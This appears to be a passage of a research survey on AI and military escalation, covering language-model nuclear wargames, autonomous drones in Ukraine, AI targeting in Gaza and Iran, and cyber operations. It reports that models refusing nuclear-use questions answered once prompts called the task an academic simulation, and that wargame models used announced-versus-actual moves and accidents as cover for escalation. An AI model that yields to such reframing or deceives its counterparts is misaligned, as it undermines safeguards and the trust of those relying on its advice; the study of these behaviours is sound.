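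The overview predicts that states will automate retaliation because people are too slow. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) studies a different motive, namely that a threat may be more credible when a machine would carry it out.

In War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, Schwartz and Horowitz give the example of Russia invading Estonia or Poland and threatening to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. NATO might doubt the threat, because carrying it out could lead to Russia's own destruction and its leaders would probably reconsider at the last moment. If a computer would launch automatically, reconsidering would not stop it. Schwartz and Horowitz's survey experiments suggest that automated threats can be more credible than ordinary ones for this reason.

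A state might therefore automate retaliation even if its officers had plenty of time to decide. Giving up control makes the threat more believable, so a system with a reliable off switch would be safer but less convincing. A government could also pretend to have no off switch. Historical evidence for this motive is limited, because the Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret, and a secret machine cannot make a threat more believable. Survey answers may also be a poor guide to how leaders would react to a real nuclear threat.

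### Early crises with language models

With language models, researchers can run the same crisis many times at little cost. Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues did this in 2024 with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), eight copies of one model each governed an invented nation for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack. Every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and sudden escalations were unpredictable. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained on human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer.

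The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared how language models and national security experts responded to a simulated crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. At one point in the scenario, the US president orders the use of an autonomous weapon in fully automatic mode, it misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the players recommend what to do next. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their answers. The models also took too little account of differences between opponents. The models in both studies are long out of date, and the studies matter now mainly because later researchers built on their designs.

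### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate experiment in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Three models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, led fictional nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted what the opponent would do. They then announced an intended action and privately chose a real one, which could be different. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. They picked from 30 options described only in words, which Payne scored on a scale from below zero for concessions to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons starts at 450, and a threat to strike the enemy's homeland with strategic nuclear weapons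 scores 850.

The table counts both sides when a model played itself, so each model appears 14 times in the first three rows. The last two rows leave out those games.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
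| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available options for conceding, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender, even when it was losing. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which happened 45 times. Real leaders have made concessions in nuclear crises. The Cuban missile crisis ended when Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey.

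Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. In games without one, the median of its highest scores was 175, the level of nuclear posturing, and it lost every game against another model. In games with a fixed last turn, the median rose to 900 and it used tactical nuclear weapons every time. Payne suggests that training on human feedback had given the model a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome.

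This resembles the overview's example of leaders who risk extinction to avoid near-certain defeat, but the gamble is easier in the game because a player about to lose on the last turn has nothing left to protect. Real crises seldom have a last turn that everyone knows in advance. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, including threats to a regime's survival, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

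GPT-5.2's past restraint also misled its opponents. In one game, it announced a serious escalation on turn 18 but made only a conventional move. Gemini interpreted this as part of a pattern of empty threats and predicted another conventional move on the next turn. GPT-5.2 then chose a nuclear campaign. A country that studied how a rival's AI had behaved in calm periods could make the same mistake.

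Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other's threats as highly credible, reached nuclear use by turn 4 and finished their game on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2, which also rated each other as credible, played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. If a state makes a believable automated threat, a determined rival may strike harder instead of backing down.

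In Payne's games, each turn ended only after both players had moved. The experiment therefore could not measure whether machines would act too fast for people to control, which is central to the idea of a flash war. The models also had full authority over nuclear weapons, which no state is known to have given a language model. Payne writes that "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions", and sees the games as a way to learn how such systems reason before governments rely on their advice.

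### Accidents in Payne's games

One rule in the games bears more directly on the overview's claim that a single error can grow into a war. With a small probability, the program replaced a player's choice with a more escalatory one, to represent a technical failure, a miscommunication or an unauthorised act. Only the affected player knew about the accident, so the opponent saw what looked like a deliberate attack.

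Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games. Small risks add up over a long crisis. An average game contained about 31 choices, so a 6 percent chance of an accident at each choice would produce at least one accident in about 85 percent of games that long.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and an accident raised it to the maximum. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning (score 950) in one case and the nuclear campaign (score 725), which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", in the other.

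Both accidents came on the last turn of a game, when the opponent could no longer respond, so they don't show an error spreading from one side to the other. They support the simpler point that an accident does most harm when a player is already close to the worst outcome. GPT-5.2 seems to have had a limit it would not cross on purpose, but a limit on a model's choices does not protect against errors in carrying them out.

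The earlier accidents suggest how an error might spread. Players could have told the opponent that an attack was a mistake, but in Payne's examples they looked for an advantage in it. GPT-5.2 treated an accident as a chance to appear dangerously unpredictable. Claude reasoned that an accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing, and Payne saw this pattern in several games. By contrast, when an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Soviet territory during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that he regretted it.

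These accidents also differ from false alarms. In Payne's games, one side really did escalate and the other misjudged only the motive, whereas Petrov's satellites reported an attack that had not happened. A direct test of false alarms would run the same crisis with and without a false warning to one player and compare how often each version ended in war.

### Whether the model or the game causes escalation

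Analysts Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, expected similar escalation in their own wargame. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes three versions of the game, a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states led by AI players. In the first two, the players set their own aims and wrote their moves freely. They avoided war both times, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear strikes.

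League and Dawson suggest that the goals set by a game, rather than the models' own tendencies, may cause the escalation. But they ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in two ways, since his gave players both a set goal and a menu of options. They propose a few hundred runs with one model to separate the effects of the goal and the menu. Even if they are right, the finding would be only partly reassuring, because armed forces give their commanders objectives and a military AI would probably have one too.

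Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models escalate because of the texts they learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide evidence about the models but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Their explanation is compatible with League and Dawson's, since a goal such as winning a dispute might lead a model to draw on texts about threats and resolve.

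Users can also reduce escalation, at least in a simple game. Elbaum and Panter repeated the 14-day game with a small open model, Mistral-7B, and changed either the instructions or the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. They ran each version ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Ask the model to balance its aims against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
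| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation helped much less, cutting the score by 8 percent. No nuclear attacks occurred in the runs with the request to think about de-escalation, compared with about six across the ten unchanged runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

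That conclusion goes further than a test of one small model can support. The game also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. A user who can make a model less aggressive with one sentence can do the opposite just as easily, and a commander who wants options for an attack is unlikely to ask for ways to de-escalate.

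### How much the wording matters

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Rian Touchent, a researcher at Sorbonne University and the French institute Inria, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a fictional conflict. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so a launch guaranteed victory. The main experiment varied only the language of the prompt. Touchent gave each model three versions of the situation, 30 times per language.

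In one version, the country was certain to win without a launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40 percent of runs in English, but never in Japanese. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. Language made little difference when only a launch could prevent defeat (97 percent in English and 90 percent in Japanese). Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least two thirds of runs whatever the language or situation.

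Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. In the version with certain victory, it launched 93 percent of the time when reasoning in English and 37 percent when reasoning in Japanese. Telling it to write out its analysis in English had raised the rate from 40 to 93 percent. When the model reasoned in Japanese, it often brought up the human and moral consequences of a launch, which the prompt never mentioned.

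Whether the models answered also depended on presenting the decision as a game. When Touchent asked directly about using nuclear weapons, several models refused, Claude Sonnet in particular. They answered once the prompt called the task an academic simulation and told them that their leaders expected to win. A launch in such a game is weak evidence of what a model would advise a real government, but an official who wanted a recommendation could get past a refusal in the same way.

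The largest of these studies found much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model advised a real nuclear-armed country and chose between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, and together with nuclear use they made up between 8 percent of answers for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, and 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model.

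All three of the 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. The model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of answers in the benchmark, but it launched in at least 93 percent of runs in Touchent's game and used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its appearances in Payne's. The length of Payne's games explains only part of the gap, because a player with a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 27 percent of games of average length. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the situation, such as an opponent who keeps attacking, a fixed deadline or an instruction to win, so no single figure describes how ready a model is to use nuclear weapons.

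On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. The difference may partly reflect real policy, since some countries threaten to use nuclear weapons early and others promise not to. Sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as an option increased the rate for three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points.

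Jensen and colleagues had no answers from human experts to compare with, so they could not tell whether the models were more aggressive than people. They also warn that their results apply only to the versions they tested, and developers have since released stronger models.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but language models may still help prepare the options those people see. When the benchmark's researchers asked the same escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of prompts. For 24 percent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asks once can't tell that another run might have given a different recommendation, and may accept the first one because of automation bias. Asking several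 times would take little effort and would reveal the disagreement, but a consistent answer could still be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

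## Automated weapons and targeting in recent wars

Recent wars offer some evidence of why armies hand decisions to machines and how much control officers keep afterwards, which a wargame cannot show. This evidence helps test the overview's claims that speed forces commanders to delegate and that people lose the power to step in. In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues cited two examples from combat, but both are less certain than their account suggests.

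### Libya in 2020 and Gaza in 2021

The overview says that fully autonomous drones were "likely first used" in Libya in March 2020. The claim comes from a 2021 report by a panel of experts that monitored the United Nations arms embargo on Libya. The panel wrote that retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones or by autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive. The report doesn't specify which of the two attacked the troops, and "remotely engaged" suggests, if anything, a remote human operator. The panel added that the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it gave no evidence that a Kargu-2 had done so and attributed no particular death to one. The manufacturer, STM, said the drone cannot attack until an operator presses a button. A weapon with an autonomous mode was therefore probably present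 in Libya, but nobody has shown that it chose a target there.

The second example is an Israeli drone swarm used over Gaza in May 2021. The evidence for the swarm itself is much better, because Israeli officers described it to the press. They said a paratroop company flew groups of networked drones on more than 30 missions, largely to find rocket-launching sites, which other weapons then hit. Software divided the search among the drones, so the case is good evidence of machines coordinating with each other. It is poor evidence that commanders gave up the decision to fire, because nothing public shows that the drones decided what to attack.

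### Why drones in Ukraine guide themselves

Most small attack drones in Ukraine carry a camera and a radio, and a pilot watches the video and steers the drone into its target. Jammers near the front line drown out the radio signal, and even without jamming it often fades in the last seconds, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings. Engineers on both sides have therefore added a small computer that takes over the steering near the end of the flight. The pilot picks out a vehicle on the screen, the software locks onto it, and the drone keeps steering towards it after the signal is lost.

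Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that self-guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs an average of almost seven drones per hit without self-guidance and between one and two with it. An army that can get this improvement from a cheap computer will want it regardless of what its enemy does.

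Commanders let drones guide themselves over the last few hundred metres because enemy jamming has already taken control away from the pilot. Speed does not explain this delegation, since a piloted drone flies as fast as a self-guided one and seldom misses because its pilot reacted too slowly. The overview mentions jamming as a limit that autonomy could overcome, but its argument about people losing control of a war depends on speed.

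Drones can also resist jamming without being autonomous. From 2024, Russia and then Ukraine flew large numbers of drones controlled through a thin optical fibre that unspools behind them. Jammers don't affect the fibre, so the pilot keeps control until impact. But the fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag, and every drone still needs its own pilot. An army short of trained pilots therefore has a reason to prefer autonomy even where jamming is not a problem.

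### The Zaporizhzhia deaths

With most Ukrainian and Russian drones, a person still chooses the target. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. The New York Times reported on 24 August that AI alone had guided the drone that killed them. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises the evidence, which comes from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators.

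The drones, a group of about six, were of a type called Molniya. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none was transmitting. Inside the wrecks, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The module was not encrypted, so they could see the stored terrain images that kept the drone on course. They said its code showed what kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack. The investigators think an operator programs the drone to fly to a place, such as a petrol station, and the drone then picks out a target there, such as a propane tank.

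The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but it does not show that the drone chose its target, since it could have been flying to fixed coordinates. The claim that it chose its target depends on the code, which Ukrainian experts, who work for one side in the war, have read and described. The Times reporters photographed Nvidia modules in two other wrecks, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

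If the investigators are right, a person decided to attack the petrol station, a civilian site, and the drone selected where on the site to strike. That still makes it an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because the final selection happened without further human action. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, spraying shrapnel. The article describes the deaths as the first from a weapon operated by AI, which implies that the Libyan case does not count as established.

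The drone had no radio, so nobody could have called it back, however slowly it flew. According to the overview, people will lose their veto when events move too fast for them to intervene, but in this case the designers removed the veto before launch.

Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza reports no known deaths from the Ukrainian tests. Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets despite export controls (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). The Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons that work without human involvement, while some experts consider them safer, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató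 a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026). A drone that recognises a tank might do less harm than one that loses contact with its pilot and crashes into a street, but that depends on what its makers have trained it to recognise.

### How software shortens the path to a strike

Much more of the AI in recent wars has been in decision-support systems, which propose targets or plans for a person to approve. An air strike normally begins when analysts compare images, intercepted calls and other reports to find a possible target. They then establish what it is, estimate the harm to civilians, match it with a weapon and send it to a commander, often with a lawyer's advice. Software can do the searching and matching in seconds, but it does not speed up the human review, which therefore takes up a growing share of the total time. If checking a target takes one hour, cutting the search from ten hours to ten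 seconds raises the check's share of the total from an eleventh to nearly all of it. A commander in a hurry can then save much time only by shortening the check.

In its war in Gaza, the Israeli army has used a system called the Gospel, which reviews surveillance data and recommends buildings and equipment to bomb. The air force had run short of targets in earlier wars. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the army, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new machinery produced 100 a day, roughly 730 times as many.

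In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six intelligence officers, that another system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They said the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, as many as 3,700 people were marked by mistake, and checking the target's sex would have caught only the women among them.

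The Israeli army denied this account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of approved targets, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle which account of the officers' conduct is correct. But it is doubtful that the pace of war made short checks necessary. A team of 100 analysts working 12-hour shifts could have spent a full hour on each of the 37,000 names in about a month, and the war went on for far longer.

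The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which Robert Work founded at the Pentagon in 2017. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan writes that Maven combined hundreds of intelligence sources to identify and rank targets. Anthropic's Claude added a reasoning layer within Maven, and Lattice, made by the company Anduril, merged data from sensors. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government has also acknowledged using Elon Musk's Grok to enable strikes.

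Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI had shortened some processes from hours or days to seconds. Some of the gains did not involve choosing targets. The head of Air Force special operations said that threat warnings used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit and now took two or three seconds, which made crews safer.

### What 1,000 targets a day leaves for each decision

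A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. A single commander approving each strike as it came up would have only that long for each, with no pauses. The time that staff could spend checking each target depends on the number of staff, which the Pentagon has not published. The table shows how long one reviewer could spend on each proposed target if all the checking happened on the first day and every reviewer worked a 12-hour shift and did nothing else.

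| Staff | One reviewer per target | Three reviewers per target | Three reviewers, half of proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 100 | 72 minutes | 24 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 2,000 | 12 hours (half the staff idle) | 8 hours | 4 hours |

In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco described how an American army corps used Maven in exercises. About 20 people matched the output of the targeting staff of more than 2,000 who worked on the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 sound decisions an hour, which would leave each of the 20 people 72 seconds per decision.

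The work on targets in Iran certainly took more than one day. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that American officials had been developing potential targets there for years and added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. Twenty people who spent four weeks checking 1,000 targets could give each one nearly seven hours. After the first day, the average rate fell to about 324 targets a day, which would give the same 20 people 44 minutes per target if one person reviewed each. A high rate of strikes is therefore compatible with careful review if people review the targets in advance, which is possible for fixed buildings but not for moving vehicles.

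### The Minab school

An attack on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), though other counts differ slightly. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, according to UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, an article on the website of Argentina's defence university. The school also had its own website.

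In March, The New York Times (2026) quoted officials who thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error in the Minab school strike and blamed ordinary human error in wartime. They said Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. In July, three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officers had repeatedly ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Investigators also found missed remarks by an analyst and intelligence systems that were not connected to each other, according to *Analyst's Missed Remark Surfaced in Iran School Strike Probe*, a June news report reposted by LampLighter (2026).

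The explanation that gives AI the largest role came from Bloomberg in September. Citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, Bloomberg listed outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI as causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises these findings, but its headline mentions only AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

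These explanations can all be true. A system that holds a ten-year-old record of a military compound will keep recommending the compound until someone corrects the record, and staff cuts leave fewer people to do it. If CNN's sources are right, the software displayed the relevant warning and people overrode it. That would make Minab a poor example of simple automation bias, since they would have accepted the software's recommendation but dismissed its warning.

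Minab is also weak evidence that the speed of war forces people to delegate decisions to machines. The school had stood behind its own wall for about a decade, and the United States chose the day on which the war began. Nothing Iran did that morning shortened the time for checking, so the hurry was a matter of policy. The overview's picture of people who cannot keep up better fits the American cruiser *Vincennes* in 1988, whose crew had only minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft was hostile. They shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, although the ship's own computer had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, not diving towards them.

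The public still does not know several facts needed to judge how much AI contributed, including who approved the strike, how long anyone looked at it, and whether Maven found the site by itself or only passed on an old entry made by a person. Egypt Independent's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that by mid-July commanders had not ordered the intelligence review that is standard after such a strike. However, an official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost at once that the school had been hit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

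### Whether people still decide

Many observers think human approval in these systems is becoming less meaningful. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small", and that mistakes will follow. He also warned that a single design flaw can cause outsized harm when one system combines so much of the intelligence. The officers who described Lavender from the inside made the same complaint.

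Others argue that commanders still make the decisions and remain responsible for them. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led American forces in the region, believes that a human made the final call at Minab, according to EconoTimes. Amodei also said in June that a human makes the final decision. Brennan takes a middle position, crediting AI with operational gains but arguing that analysts must know when to question its recommendations.

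Both sides could be describing the same officer, who has full authority to refuse and almost never does. The rate of refusal, and the share of refusals that turned out to be right, would help distinguish the two accounts. Refusing one proposal in five would suggest that reviewers were checking them carefully, while refusing one in 5,000 would suggest that they were not, unless the proposals were nearly perfect. Neither the United States nor Israel has published such figures for these wars.

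Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" matters more than who decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing practice will repeat such errors faster. He says armed forces rarely ask for features that would protect civilians, so they don't get them.

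The aftermath of the Minab strike has so far not matched the overview's prediction that commanders would escape blame by pointing to a malfunction. The first officials to speak blamed people and said the technology was not at fault. A UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but no public finding has yet named anyone as responsible. Secrecy and delay, rather than claims of a malfunction, have protected those involved.

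### What strategies and rules require

The competitive argument appears openly in American policy. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, issued a strategy for an "AI-first" force. In it he describes military AI as a race that the faster side wins, and asks the Pentagon to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This closely matches the trade-off described in the overview, in which competitors accept a danger because they fear falling behind.

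Hegseth's orders are narrower than the slogans. He told the department to make new commercial AI models available to its staff within 30 days of their release, set up a body that can waive internal requirements, and started projects that include AI agents for planning campaigns and managing battles. These orders speed up adoption, but they don't direct commanders to let machines fire without approval.

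Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The Pentagon therefore already accepts speed as a reason for automation when defending a fixed place or a crewed vehicle, where an operator can still switch the system off. The directive also applies only to weapons. Maven does not need the review because a person approves what it proposes, even if that person has very little time to decide.

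Chinese military writing makes the argument even more directly. In a 2017 CNAS report, Elsa Kania quoted Chen Hanghui of a Chinese army command college, who expected a battlefield "singularity" that would force armies to hand machines much of the decision-making. Chen was writing as an academic, not issuing orders. China's 2019 defence white paper says only that intelligent warfare is "on the horizon". The Communist Party also insists on tight control over its army, so Chinese leaders have a reason to distrust machines that act alone. Writing like Chen's can still contribute to a race, because officers in each country read the other's most ambitious theorists and plan for what they describe.

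The Iran war fits poorly with the view that the faster side wins. By July, after thousands of strikes, Cooper reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers dared to enter the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) places the campaign in a long line of failures of strategic air power. Iran, the slower side, has neither collapsed nor had to automate to survive. However, the two air forces were very unequal, so the war provides little evidence about what would happen if two equally fast ones fought.

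### Cyber operations

Attackers often need months to get into a network, which is one thing that has kept cyber conflicts from escalating quickly, but this constraint is weakening. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, so the models had to find its weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost a median of 168 dollars. A model had first beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network only that April.

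The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. The result shows that a machine can now break into an undefended network cheaply, but the institute did not test a network defended by another machine. Defenders can also use the same models to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them.

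In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese state sponsored had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, at times sending several requests a second. People stepped in at four to six points in each campaign to make the risky decisions, such as whether to move from scouting a network to breaking in. They had time to do this because an hour's delay usually doesn't matter in espionage.

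Automatic cyber defence is routine, and commercial security software blocks suspicious traffic and isolates infected computers without human approval. No state has publicly acknowledged a system that counter-attacks by itself. The closest thing to an exchange of attacks between machines was a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which seven computers attacked each other's software and repaired their own with no people involved. The contest took place on a closed network with a referee, and the machines attacked to score points rather than to retaliate.

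Governments that wanted faster responses have mostly moved the decision to other people. In 2018 President Trump replaced a rule that sent major cyber operations through a long review by several agencies, and let the defense secretary approve more of them. A 2025 Japanese law lets police and soldiers disable servers used in an attack, normally with prior approval from an independent body. Secret systems may work differently.

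### No flash war on record

By December 2026 there was no public record of a flash war. This offers little reassurance, because no known conflict has had the necessary conditions: machines on both sides with standing permission to retaliate, each able to set off the other. Russian and Ukrainian drones come closest to meeting the first condition, since some of them attack without approval. But a drone that flies to a petrol station and looks for a propane tank does not react to the enemy's drones, so it cannot start a spiral of retaliation. In Iran, the American side used machines to propose targets to people.

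There have been almost no crises between forces with automatic retaliation, so the historical record hardly limits how high the risk of escalation could be. Even if ten such crises had occurred and all had ended quietly, a 26 percent risk in each would still produce that result one time in 20. If there had been 100 crises, all quiet, the risk that would produce that result one time in 20 would be about 3 percent.

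In recent wars, armed forces with access to fast AI have used it to automate searching, sorting and the last stretch of a drone's flight, but have not rushed to give it the power to retaliate. In the tasks they have automated, the benefit is clear and a mistake does not immediately trigger a response from the enemy's automated systems. This is evidence against the idea that competition pushes armed forces to automate every decision at the same rate. It is less reassuring about a war between major powers, in which each side might expect to lose its command posts within minutes.

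Near misses would be more informative than the absence of a disaster, but governments tend to hide them. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 stayed secret until the 1990s, and a similar incident with an automated system could stay secret just as long.

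## Jobs: are firms replacing workers, and is competition the cause?

The overview's claims about business are easier to check than its claims about war, because firms leave payroll records, while governments can hide a military near miss for decades. According to the overview, firms will replace people with AI because those that don't will lose to rivals that do. This is happening only if AI can do the work, firms are using it to employ fewer people, and pressure from rivals is the reason. In public debate, people tend to treat evidence for one of these as evidence for all three.

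### What AI can do on paid freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, whose researchers wrote the overview, and the data company Scale AI have tested how well AI can do paid work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. One project was to make a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another was to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours, and the median cost was 200 dollars. The averages were 28.9 hours and 633 dollars.

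An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and works alone. Three human evaluators then compare the result with the professional's work. The agent passes if at least two think a reasonable client would accept its work as meeting the brief at least as well as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 percent of the projects. These were mostly cheap ones, worth $1,720 in total out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent.

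The pass rate has since risen quickly. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Better testing methods probably explain part of the early rise. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. But employers can use the same methods, so the higher figures are the relevant ones for jobs.

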